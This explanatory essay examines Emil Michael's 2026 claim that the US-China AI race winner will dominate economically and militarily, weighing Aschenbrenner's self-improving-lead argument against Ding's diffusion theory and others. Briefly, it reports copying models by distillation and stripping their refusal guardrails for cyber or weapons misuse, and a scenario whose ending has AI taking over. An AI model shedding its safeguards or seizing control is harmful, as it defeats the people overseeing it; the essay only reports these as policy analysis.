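# Emil Michael's claim that the winner of the AI race will dominate economically and militarily

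## What Emil Michael said, and what the claim means

The AI race is the contest, chiefly between the United States and China, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). In August 2026 Emil Michael, the US Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, said that whichever of the two countries wins will dominate economically and militarily.

Michael oversees the Pentagon's AI work, so his view of the race affects what the American military buys and how fast. Some critics think a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first. Others think the race is the main danger, because it pushes both countries to build systems that nobody yet knows how to control.

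### The exchange on stage

Michael made the remark at "AI is Here: What to Fear, What to Embrace", a policy event held by the conservative news site Breitbart. Breitbart's Matthew Boyle questioned him on stage. The exchange took place on Tuesday 25 August 2026, according to Breitbart's report the next day, though the site's tags give the date as the 26th.

Boyle asked what would happen if the United States lost to China. Michael answered that in the 20th century military power led to technological dominance and then to economic dominance, but that in the 21st century technology comes first and determines the other two. He added that the winner's currency is the reserve currency. Central banks hold the reserve currency, and much of the world's trade and debt is priced in it. Today it is the dollar.

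The last sentence Breitbart quotes from Michael is garbled and concerns only economics. The military half of the claim therefore rests on the sentences before it, where he described technology as the source of both economic and military power. Including military dominance in the claim is a fair reading of his answer and consistent with what he had said elsewhere. But he was speaking to an interviewer, so his wording can't be parsed as closely as that of a strategy document.

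If military power comes first, a country with the strongest armed forces has some protection against falling behind in technology. It loses that protection if technology comes first, and the United States could then lose its economic and military position together by losing one contest, which explains the alarm in Michael's answer. The history is open to dispute, though, since one could as easily say that American industry came first in the 20th century and paid for the ships and aircraft.

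Even if technology decides which country dominates, Michael's theory also depends on AI being the deciding technology, ahead of energy, manufacturing, biotechnology and everything else in which the United States and China compete. If the mechanism works, it would work just as well for China as for the United States.

The event's sponsor had a stake in this view. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported that the sponsor was Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, founded the group in March 2026 to support President Trump's AI agenda. He told Fox News at the time, "America will win the AI race against China, period" (*New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*).

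The group pledged $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections, but Hashim found that the money never came. The group set up a political action committee, then dissolved it before it had raised or spent anything. Two of the group's three listed directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm founded by David Sacks, who was the White House's AI "czar" and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. Craft says that it is not a donor to the group or involved with it, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

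This helps explain the setting of Michael's claim, but doesn't make the claim false. In the autumn of 2026, Sacks and the group were both arguing against AI companies' calls for a government-coordinated slowdown, and the belief that the winner takes everything is about the best argument against slowing down.

### Michael and his office

Michael is a dealmaker by background. He was born in Egypt, grew up in the United States, and studied at Harvard and Stanford Law School. He worked briefly at Goldman Sachs, and in 1999 he joined Tellme Networks, a voice-recognition company that Microsoft later bought for about $800 million. From 2009 to 2011 he worked at the Pentagon as a special assistant to Defense Secretary Robert Gates.

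He is best known for his time at Uber, the ride-hailing company, where he was chief business officer from 2013 to 2017 and a close lieutenant of its chief executive, Travis Kalanick. According to his official biography, the Department of War's *Emil Michael*, he drove fundraising of more than $20 billion there. Lazarus (2026), in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*, puts the total Uber raised in those years at nearly $15 billion. In 2014 BuzzFeed reported that he had suggested paying researchers to look into the private lives of journalists who covered Uber, for which he apologised. He left after an outside investigation into the company's workplace.

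Trump picked Michael for the Pentagon in December 2024, and he took office in May 2025 after the Senate confirmed him by 54 votes to 43. On 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, placed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office under him. Feinberg wrote that the purpose was to drive AI adoption across the department, according to his memo as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). By January 2026 Michael was the department's sole chief technology officer, with six innovation organisations under him, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. One of the six is DARPA, which funds the military's most speculative research.

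He also sits on Trump's "super intelligence" task force. In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, he vowed to use export controls, among other executive tools, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. So he wants American companies to win the race, and he wants the government to have leverage over them. His public dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over the limits it set on military use reflects the same aim.

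Months before the August remark, Lazarus described Michael as arguing in public that the quickest mover in AI would dominate the wars of the future. When he presented a new technology strategy, Michael said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era," and he wrote in an internal memo that the department must become "AI-First". He testified before the Senate in May 2026, and he has rejected the idea of a treaty with China. In the Breitbart answer, he added the claim about economic dominance and mentioned the dollar.

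On 5 September 2025 Trump signed an executive order that lets Michael's department, the Department of Defense, call itself the Department of War as a secondary title. Only Congress can change the legal name. The House voted 216 to 212 to do so on 22 July 2026, as part of a defence bill, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming as part of an annual defense bill* (2026). A Senate committee has its own, differently worded version. EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law* shows that in late October the name still rested on the executive order alone. Michael's office is therefore called Under Secretary of War on the department's website and Under Secretary of Defense in the statute book.

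### The terms of the argument

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which its developer sets by training it on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Training and running such models takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Compute is physical and expensive, and governments can restrict its export, which is why so much of American policy towards China concerns chips.

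Know-how is harder to keep within one country. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. Chinese companies have tended to do this, while the leading American ones mostly keep their parameters private. Rivals can still copy much of a private model's ability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, at far lower cost. They only need to be able to put enough questions to the model.

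Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy or an army, and it can lag invention by decades. The lag tends to be longest for a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use and that changes how they work. Electricity is the standard example. Factories had to change their layouts before they benefited much from electric motors. Most people on every side of this debate expect AI to be a general-purpose technology, but they disagree about whether it will spread as slowly as earlier ones did.

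Whether the claim is plausible also depends heavily on how capable AI becomes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Someone who expects superintelligence soon will find Michael's claim much easier to believe than someone who expects only a better office assistant, and much of the disagreement over the claim comes from this difference in forecasts.

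In ordinary speech, "dominance" is a loose term. A country whose best models are six months better than its rival's is ahead, but it is dominant only if its advantage is so large and lasting that rivals must accept its terms, for example on trade or in a territorial dispute. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Michael's claim does not require a lead that extreme, but it does require more than being ahead, so evidence that the United States is ahead is not yet evidence for his claim.

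### Four claims in one

Michael's sentence is short, but it can be true only if four separate things are true:

1. There is a race, and a country can win it.
2. The winner's lead lasts.
3. The lead turns into wealth, enough of it to settle whose currency the world uses.
4. The lead turns into military power.

Whether a country can win the AI race depends on what counts as winning, which is hard to define. In the Hoover Institution's podcast episode *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, distinguishes three races: for the most capable models, for the spread of AI at home, and for its spread abroad. A country could win one of these and lose the others. For example, American companies might build the best models while most of the world's businesses run on cheaper Chinese ones. We couldn't tell from Michael's claim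 which country had won in that case, and both governments might claim to have won.

The claim could be defended by specifying which race matters, but Michael's answer doesn't do that. His work at the Pentagon supports two readings, because he wants the best models and also wants the whole workforce to have them. The claim is usually taken to be about the race to build the most advanced models, which is also the reading that makes it most distinctive. If "winning" means getting the most wealth and military power out of AI, the claim is true by definition and is no help in deciding what to do.

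Being first in AI leads to the dominance Michael describes only if the lead lasts long enough to turn better models into something a rival can't ignore, such as a much more productive economy or a different kind of army, or if being ahead makes the lead itself grow. Turning better models into such an advantage takes longer in some fields than in others. A six-month lead is of little use to an army that takes five years to buy a new weapon, but it could matter a great deal in cyberattack, where a better model can be put to use within days.

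Whether a lead in AI makes a country wealthier depends on who gets the gains. The companies that build frontier models may capture them, or competition may push prices down until most of the benefit goes to the people and firms that use the models, in whatever country they are. Being rich and inventive also does not guarantee that a country will issue the currency others want to hold.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination. He lists what the race story tends to leave out, including manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. He was answering an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rather than Michael, but the same questions apply to Michael's claim. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need enough military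 capability to deter an attack. But he objects that people assert the link between leading in AI and dominating far more often than they demonstrate it.

He also raises a question that challenges all four claims. If AI becomes powerful enough to make factories, alliances and everything else irrelevant, why assume that the United States will still control it? The more powerful AI must be for the claim to be true, the more pressing this question becomes.

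Michael's claim requires all four steps to hold, so doubts about each one compound. For illustration, a reader who gave the first step an 80 percent chance, and each later step an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones held, would give the whole claim about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴). Parts of the claim could also be true even if the whole is not. A lead might bring military superiority without much effect on the dollar, or great wealth without any power to dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival.

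## The case that the leader in AI will dominate

Michael gave his fullest reasons on 19 May 2026, three months before the Breitbart event, when he testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked him to explain "in English for the public" why the United States had to win the classified AI race, and what would happen if China won it. His answer, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), was entirely about security.

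### Michael's answer to Senator Slotkin

Michael first said that Chinese developers copy American models by distilling them "for a fraction of the price", then remove the guardrails that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Someone could then use the copy for cyberattacks or to make biological or chemical weapons. He called this "a very dangerous imbalance" and said he worried about it a lot.

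The worry about distillation is serious, but it has little to do with who is ahead. A distilled copy is made from an existing model, so China could make one and strip out its safeguards even while the United States was well ahead. A bigger American lead would give China a better model to copy. This part of Michael's answer is a good argument for American companies to protect their models, but a weaker argument for racing.

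On weapons, Michael said that the Chinese Communist Party can direct the country's AI industry to build whatever it wants, while the Pentagon has to reach agreements with private companies. He wanted to use those companies' models for work in physics, aerodynamics and materials science to make American weapons more lethal and accurate. If better models produce better designs, the country that leads in AI would get better missiles and aircraft, provided it can also build them.

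The same concern lies behind his dispute with Anthropic. Later in the hearing he told Senator Gary Peters, another Michigan Democrat, that the Pentagon's contract with the company ruled out weapons development, battlefield management, directing missile interceptors and targeting an enemy's military infrastructure, even in a war. He said seven of the eight companies he dealt with had accepted all lawful uses. In his view, even the best technology is useless to the armed forces if its maker can shut it off because it dislikes what they are doing with it.

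Michael's last point was that China will use AI to spy in ways the United States has not yet contemplated. He cited Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that got into American phone networks and individual phones, and warned that AI could make such intrusions faster and deeper.

He had also promised to cover "some of the economic implications", but never did. His argument is therefore only about military danger, and it is fairly restrained, since he doesn't describe China dictating terms to the United States. When Slotkin asked how a democracy could win this race and keep its values, he said that chips, power, innovation and capital formation gave the United States a lead of 6 to 12 months, "and maybe we could extend it".

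### The Reagan forum

Michael had sounded more confident in December 2025 at the Reagan National Defense Forum, a yearly gathering of officials, officers and contractors in California. He told a panel there that the four leading AI companies were all American, that the United States had the most advanced chips, and that its administration was removing obstacles to new energy supplies and data centres.

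He worried about how much China can do once it makes something a national priority. Its government can give orders from the top and connect its data sets faster, it has more people to put on AI research, and Huawei is developing chips to rival Nvidia's. He called the American companies "crown jewels of America for our economy and for our military", according to the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), a transcript of the panel. He added that the adversary has no rules in cyberspace, and that "we are going to be sitting ducks" unless the United States imposed consequences on attackers.

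His fellow panellists said more about how AI turns into military power. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, sought "decision superiority", because the side that sees, understands and acts first can reach its objective with fewer losses. Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who backs defence companies, described a 180-foot crewless ship that could carry as many weapons as a destroyer more than 400 feet long. Horacio Rozanski, chief executive of the contractor Booz Allen, expected AI agents to be attacking networks in 2026 with essentially no human involved.

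Lonsdale also made the sort of economic case that Michael left out in the Senate. He said that American service industries pay about $5 trillion a year in wages, and that more than $2 trillion of that goes to kinds of work where AI has already been shown to at least double productivity.

Lonsdale and Rozanski both have a business interest in the Pentagon buying AI, and nobody on the panel argued against them. Any commander would still want the advantages they described, but they didn't show that these advantages would last. A rival a few months behind in AI might have the same ships and agents a few months later.

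### A view held by the White House and in both parties

Michael was repeating his government's position. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. Its introduction says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". A White House press release the next day, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), presented the plan as the start of "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance". At the summit where he launched the plan, Trump said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it.

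The word "ecosystem" in that introduction covers chips, data centres, software and customers as well as the best model, so the plan already left open which race matters.

Trump has put the idea more bluntly. In September 2026 he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins" (Bolt, 2026, *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*). Bolt, not Trump, explains the line as a point about economic strength and military dominance, which is close to Michael's claim. Trump has also described the American lead as larger than most experts do. In January 2026 he said it was "a lot", while experts cited in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) measured it in months.

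Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that AI appeals to Trump partly because it offers him a race with China that America is currently winning, a historic construction boom, and a vision of American supremacy. That may explain why the president took up the idea so readily, but not why Democrats hold it too.

In her opening statement at the May hearing, Slotkin compared AI to the nuclear race and said she wanted the public to understand that "who gets to the most capable AI first does really matter." She expected the outcome to depend on people, chips and power, a list that overlaps heavily with Michael's. In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chip companies serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who disagrees with Banks on most issues, backed it.

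There is less agreement about policy than about the stakes. Slotkin used the nuclear comparison again to criticize the administration. She said the government paid for and ran the project that built the atomic bomb, and Congress then oversaw the technology closely. It did not tell private companies to "go bonkers". She had introduced a bill to keep a human involved in life-and-death decisions, including any decision to launch nuclear weapons.

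The idea is also older than this administration. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share what it learned. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. By then, comparing AI to the atomic bomb had become the standard way of describing the race in Washington. The comparison conveys urgency, but it doesn't explain how a better AI model would let anyone dominate the world, which is much less obvious than the military use of a bomb.

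### From a lead of months to a decisive strategic advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, explained how the leader in AI could come to dominate in *Situational Awareness*, an essay he published in June 2024. Much of his argument was not new. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that once a machine was cleverer than people, it could design still cleverer machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "decisive strategic advantage" into the AI debate with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Aschenbrenner tied these ideas to current trends, a timeline and the contest with China.

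Aschenbrenner's argument starts with AI doing AI research. Once models can do the work of the engineers who build them, a company can run millions of copies day and night. He estimated that better algorithms were making AI training about three times more efficient each year (half an order of magnitude), which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over ten years. He thought automated researchers might make ten years of that progress in one. He accepted that the need for chips to run experiments would slow them down, but he expected them to waste fewer experiments than people do.

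This step is now less hypothetical than it was in 2024. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026 partly because of "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

If research speeds up in this way, a fixed lead in time becomes a growing lead in capability. Suppose the capability of the best American models doubles every year and China follows the same path six months behind. American models then stay about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones. If capability comes to double every month and China is still six months behind, American models become 64 times as capable. Capability isn't really a single number, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why believers care so much about a few months.

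Bostrom made the same point by comparing the leader's head start with the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If that transition takes weeks, a leader with a six-month head start will finish it before anyone else begins, but if it takes decades, several countries will go through it at about the same time and none of them will end up in charge.

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligent systems to do decades of military research in a few years and to produce hacking tools that could cripple an opponent's forces, swarms of tiny drones, and weapons nobody has thought of yet. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence might give as large an advantage as the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War of 1991, when its technology was a generation ahead and it destroyed a large Iraqi army in a ground war of about 100 hours. He thought such a lead might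 even undercut nuclear deterrence, which is probably the most contested part of the argument.

The leader then has to make its position permanent. It could use its advantage to stop rivals from building comparable systems, by sabotaging their data centres or threatening them. Aschenbrenner most feared that a dictatorship would win the race, because a government whose soldiers and police are machines would never have to worry about a mutiny or a revolution. He hoped the United States would use its own lead to offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on what they could build.

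Others have since made versions of the argument that depend less on war. In January 2025 Amodei raised the possibility that, because AI can help to make better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Later that year Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, examined whether a country with such a lead could outgrow the rest of the world economically without attacking anybody. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, follows the same chain from automated research to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant it as a warning, and in one of its two endings the AI takes over.

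The argument depends most on the rival being unable to copy the leader's models. If China can distil each new American model soon after its release, the leader keeps paying for progress that both countries enjoy, and the gap doesn't widen. Michael's own testimony about distillation is therefore evidence against the strongest form of his claim. Believers can reply that a company could use its best models only for internal research, so that outsiders can't query them. The models could still be stolen, which is why Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter to security at the AI companies.

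### Which version Michael's words support

A more modest version of the claim doesn't depend on any of this. It treats AI as one more source of national strength, like steel, oil or a good university system. The country that leads gets better weapons, better intelligence and a more productive economy, and it would be foolish to give these up. But its rival gets most of the same things a little later, and the two keep competing as great powers do.

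Almost all the reasons Michael has given fit the modest version. In his answer to Slotkin, he talked about threats and staying ahead, and at the Reagan forum he talked about industries and banks that need defending. He didn't mention self-improving AI, superintelligence, or a self-reinforcing lead in either place. He told the senators that he had cut the Pentagon's list of critical technologies from 14 to six. Applied AI is on the list with biomanufacturing, logistics, quantum and battlefield information, directed energy, and hypersonic missiles. Someone who expected AI to settle everything within a few years would have little reason to spread his effort across six technologies.

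Slotkin asked Michael why, if winning mattered so much, the administration was letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Michael answered that the White House had decided that selling chips two versions behind the best would keep Chinese developers using American technology and make China less eager to build its own chip industry. He said the total under discussion was smaller than the 250,000 chips in the largest American data centre. This is a sensible enough argument about market share, but it would be a strange one from somebody who thought that a few months' lead might decide who runs the world. He was explaining the president's decision, though, and may have privately disagreed with it.

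Michael states the strong version of the claim when he says "dominate" and when he theorizes that technology now decides economic and military power, but the reasons he gives are for the modest version. He may also believe the argument for the strong version, since he sits on the president's superintelligence task force and presumably hears it there. Still, a reader who wants to defend his August remark as worded has to rely on Aschenbrenner's reasoning.

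### What believers conclude for American law

People who hold this view have used it mainly to argue against regulation, especially state laws. At the Reagan forum, Michael said that rules "at a local level" must not slow AI companies down. Lonsdale counted more than a thousand proposed AI laws across the 50 states and said the United States could not beat China if they all passed. Rozanski thought a patchwork of state rules, under which no company could reach full scale, would be "fatal".

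Trump had been making the same case in public for weeks. *Trump calls for federal AI standards, end to state 'patchwork' regulations* (Bussey, 2025) reports that on 18 November 2025 he attacked the "patchwork" of state rules as a threat to economic growth. In the same message he argued that China could gain ground while America overregulated itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*. In December he promised an order establishing "One Rulebook". He wrote that the United States was beating every other country but that this would not last if 50 states had a say in the rules, according to a post quoted in Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*.

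He signed the order later that month. A president can't repeal a state's law, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on such laws from a budget bill. California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois pressed ahead with AI laws despite the order, according to *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026).

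The complaint about 50 different rulebooks is reasonable, but a strict federal law would fix the inconsistency just as well as a lenient one. Lonsdale more or less granted this. He said the attempt to override the states had failed because its backers wanted to do it "without holding AI accountable at all", and he favoured a compromise with protections for children and copyright owners and some transparency from the big companies.

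By September 2026 Trump was rejecting federal limits as well. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all asked for more government oversight. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, ABC News reported. The administration has promoted the same approach abroad. In August it got the G20 countries, including China and Russia, to sign the Carolina Principles, which according to Bolt urge governments to avoid new regulators for AI and to save new rules for demonstrated harms. The principles are not binding, but if China followed them, there would be less reason to fear falling behind a less regulated rival.

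Michael's position that month was that the country needed no new AI law, because product liability and executive power were enough. Product liability law lets people sue a manufacturer for harm from a defective product. It appeals to someone who cares about speed because it gives companies a reason to be careful without making them wait for permission. But it applies only after the damage is done, and a company can't pay out more than it has, so it suits a faulty product better than a catastrophe. It is also mostly state law, so it varies across the same 50 states whose AI rules the administration wants to override.

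Executive power covers what the president and his officials can do under existing laws, such as imposing the export controls Michael has threatened or applying the supply-chain-risk label the Pentagon put on Anthropic. Michael opposes rules fixed in advance by Congress or the states. He would let the president and the Pentagon decide how to treat the companies.

How far the race justifies this depends on which version of the claim is true. On the modest version, if a safety rule delays American companies by two months, the country loses two months of a useful advantage, which may be worth it to avoid an accident. On the strong version, those two months could be the whole lead, so delay looks intolerable. But ordinary business law also looks least adequate if the strong version is true, and some of the people who have thought hardest about that version don't favour leaving the companies alone.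 Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the work in a secret national project, and Amodei now wants to go slower.

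## The case that using AI widely matters more than inventing it

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on who builds the best model first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, came to a different view by studying what decided earlier technological revolutions. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries have gained most from using a technology throughout their economies, whoever invented it. Microsoft and former British prime minister Rishi Sunak have taken an interest in the book, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

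### Two ways a technology can raise a country

The older explanation for the rise of great powers focuses on leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries. A country that comes to dominate one earns outsized profits while its rivals catch up, and pulls ahead of them. The gains arrive early and come mostly from one or two industries. A government that believes this will spend heavily on research, train a small scientific elite and try to stop its inventions from leaking abroad.

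Ding thinks the bigger gains come from general-purpose technologies, but that these gains can take four or five decades to arrive because every industry has to work out its own way of using the technology. Factories, for example, had to change their layouts to benefit from electric motors.

In Ding's theory, the first countries to use a new technology widely are those with the most people able to do this ordinary work of adapting it. He calls the schools and courses that train them "skill infrastructure". In Britain's industrial revolution it included night lectures for mechanics, and in the computer age it meant degrees in computer science. A country also benefits from having brilliant inventors, but it can import inventions from elsewhere.

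Ding agrees with much of Michael's claim. In *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), he describes a regular pattern in which one country sustains faster productivity growth, becomes the leading economy and then turns its wealth into military strength. Michael gave a similar order on stage, but he thinks it is new in this century, while Ding finds it in the 18th. They disagree about what winning the race consists of. If Ding is right, a country could trail in frontier models and still become the dominant power.

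### What three industrial revolutions show

In explaining British industrialisation, Ding puts more weight on iron machinery, which spread gradually through many trades, than on cotton mills and James Watt's steam engine, which feature in the familiar account. He thinks Britain outpaced France and the Netherlands because it had more machinists and mechanics who could install and adapt the new machines.

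Britain is a poor test of the two theories because it led in both cotton and mechanisation, so either theory would predict its rise. Economic historians also disagree about how broad its progress was. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that productivity grew quickly in only a few industries, above all cotton. Peter Temin argued from trade figures that Britain was getting better at making a wide range of goods, and Ding's argument depends on Temin being right. Robert Allen offers a different explanation, that Britain's high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth buying.

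The second case, from about 1870 to 1914, distinguishes between the theories more clearly. Germany led the world in chemicals and had the best research laboratories, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which let American workers assemble sewing machines and later bicycles without filing each piece to fit. The land-grant universities extended the training of mechanical engineers across the country, well beyond the elite institutions.

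The United States also had a vast home market, abundant minerals and millions of immigrants. Stephen Broadberry's sector-by-sector comparison of the two economies raises a more difficult objection. He found that the United States overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and by becoming more productive in services. American factory workers were already much more productive than British ones in 1870, so the spread of machine tools after that date can't explain much of the change. Diffusion may still explain it, since American railways, shops and offices quickly took up new methods, but these were not the methods Ding emphasises.

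Ding's best case is Japan, whose companies took much of the world market in consumer electronics and key semiconductor components in the 1980s. Henry Kissinger warned that this economic strength would turn into military power, and a poll late in the decade found Americans more worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union. Under the leading-sector theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Instead, its productivity reached about 90 percent of the American level and stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that this happened because Japan trained too few software engineers, so computers spread more slowly through its economy, while American universities built up computer science quickly and drew in talent from abroad.

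In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) accept that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but they question much of the rest of Ding's argument. David Kang, one of the contributors, explains Japan's failure to match the American economy differently. He argues that Japan had too few people ever to do so and was reluctant to reform, and he notes that its economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019.

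Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65 percent for China's now. That figure overstates Japan's position because the yen was unusually strong. But Japan was clearly a serious challenger, and its failure is good evidence that leading in electronics was not enough. It is weaker evidence that slow computerisation caused the failure, because a huge bubble in land and share prices burst at the same time and left Japanese banks with bad debts for a decade. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy played a part.

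He also points to the Soviet Union, which trained large numbers of scientists and launched the first satellite but could not computerise its planned economy. He then compares a wider set of countries to see whether those that trained more software engineers made more use of computers. This evidence makes it hard to believe that invention alone brings dominance. It is less certain that diffusion does, because three revolutions are a small sample and, as Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out, not every country that spreads technology well becomes a leading power.

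Daniel Drezner doubts that the theory can guide anyone in advance. General-purpose technologies are easy to identify afterwards, and a lag of decades is longer than any politician will plan for. Ding answers that patents give early clues, since a general-purpose technology turns up in patents from many fields. Identifying the technology is less of a problem with AI, which most people already expect to be general-purpose.

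Ding himself thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because it has a wider base of software skills and its companies have adopted digital tools faster. He also thinks Washington is neglecting this advantage while it tries to stop inventions from leaking to China, and that turning away Chinese students is self-destructive. So the diffusion theory doesn't necessarily favour China, though people often cite it as if it did.

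### Kahl and Graylin on the finish line

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden and now teaches at Stanford, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) that the United States and China are competing in several fields at once and that a lead in one does not automatically carry over to the others. American companies lead in the most capable models and control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute, while Chinese companies control roughly 10 percent. China could still lead in cheap models for the rest of the world and in AI for factories, vehicles and other machines. Kahl calls the likely result an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which neither country wins outright.

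Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*: innovation, use by national security agencies, use in the economy, influence over the technology other countries adopt, and a race to the bottom, which Kahl thinks both countries should avoid.

He worries most about physical production. A drug or missile designed by AI still has to be made in a factory, and China has far more factories. In the podcast interview *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, Chivvis and Kahl (2025) discuss a future in which AI deepens the present division of labour, with the United States selling services to the world and China making the world's goods. An American lead in models would then be valuable, but it would not let the United States dictate terms to the country that makes most of what it buys.

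Kahl's argument depends on the best models staying only slightly better than the next best for everyday tasks. He says the difference is already marginal for drafting text, translating, routine coding and customer service. That is a sensible point about today's office work, but it is weaker for tasks that only the very best models can do, such as research. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on those tasks.

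Alvin Graylin, now at the Asia Society, spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), he goes further, arguing that AI has no threshold at which one side wins for good. He notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. He thinks models are becoming a commodity, like steel or grain, and that the advantage will pass to whoever uses them best.

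Graylin thinks American companies are pursuing AGI and superintelligence, while most Chinese ones want models good enough to put to work. His best evidence is that Beijing held back from buying the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, after the Trump administration agreed to sell it to China. He told Lindsay, in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, that the chip was probably twice as good as anything Huawei was making, so a country in a hurry to reach AGI would have bought it. China preferred to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers.

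The refusal does show that Beijing didn't put speed above everything else. But a government that expected a long race to AGI might also have refused the chips, so that the United States could not cut off its supply at a critical moment. Graylin concedes that one or two Chinese laboratories do want to build AGI. He also has to explain why so many Chinese companies keep releasing models close to the American frontier if they only want models that are good enough.

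### The stag hunt

Graylin thinks Washington has also misunderstood the incentives. He says American policy treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. He prefers to compare it to a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and hunting hares. They can catch the stag only together, and it feeds each of them for a month. Either can catch hares alone, which provide food for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

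Counting a month as four weeks, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first in each cell:

| Weeks of food (US, China) | China hunts the stag | China hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **US hunts the stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **US hunts hares** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither hunter gains by changing course alone. Either both hunt the stag or both hunt hares. Hunting the stag is better for both but riskier. If the United States thinks China will join in with probability *p*, hunting the stag brings it 4*p* weeks of food on average, while hunting hares brings one week for certain. It should therefore hunt the stag only if *p* is greater than a quarter.

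In Graylin's stag hunt, superintelligence is the stag, and the hares are practical uses of AI in factories, hospitals and schools. He thinks the United States is hunting the stag alone and is on course to catch nothing, while China collects hares. He wants both countries to hunt hares first, then go after the stag together once they know more about the dangers. He accepts that a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a better model than the stag hunt for national security, but he thinks talking would help there too.

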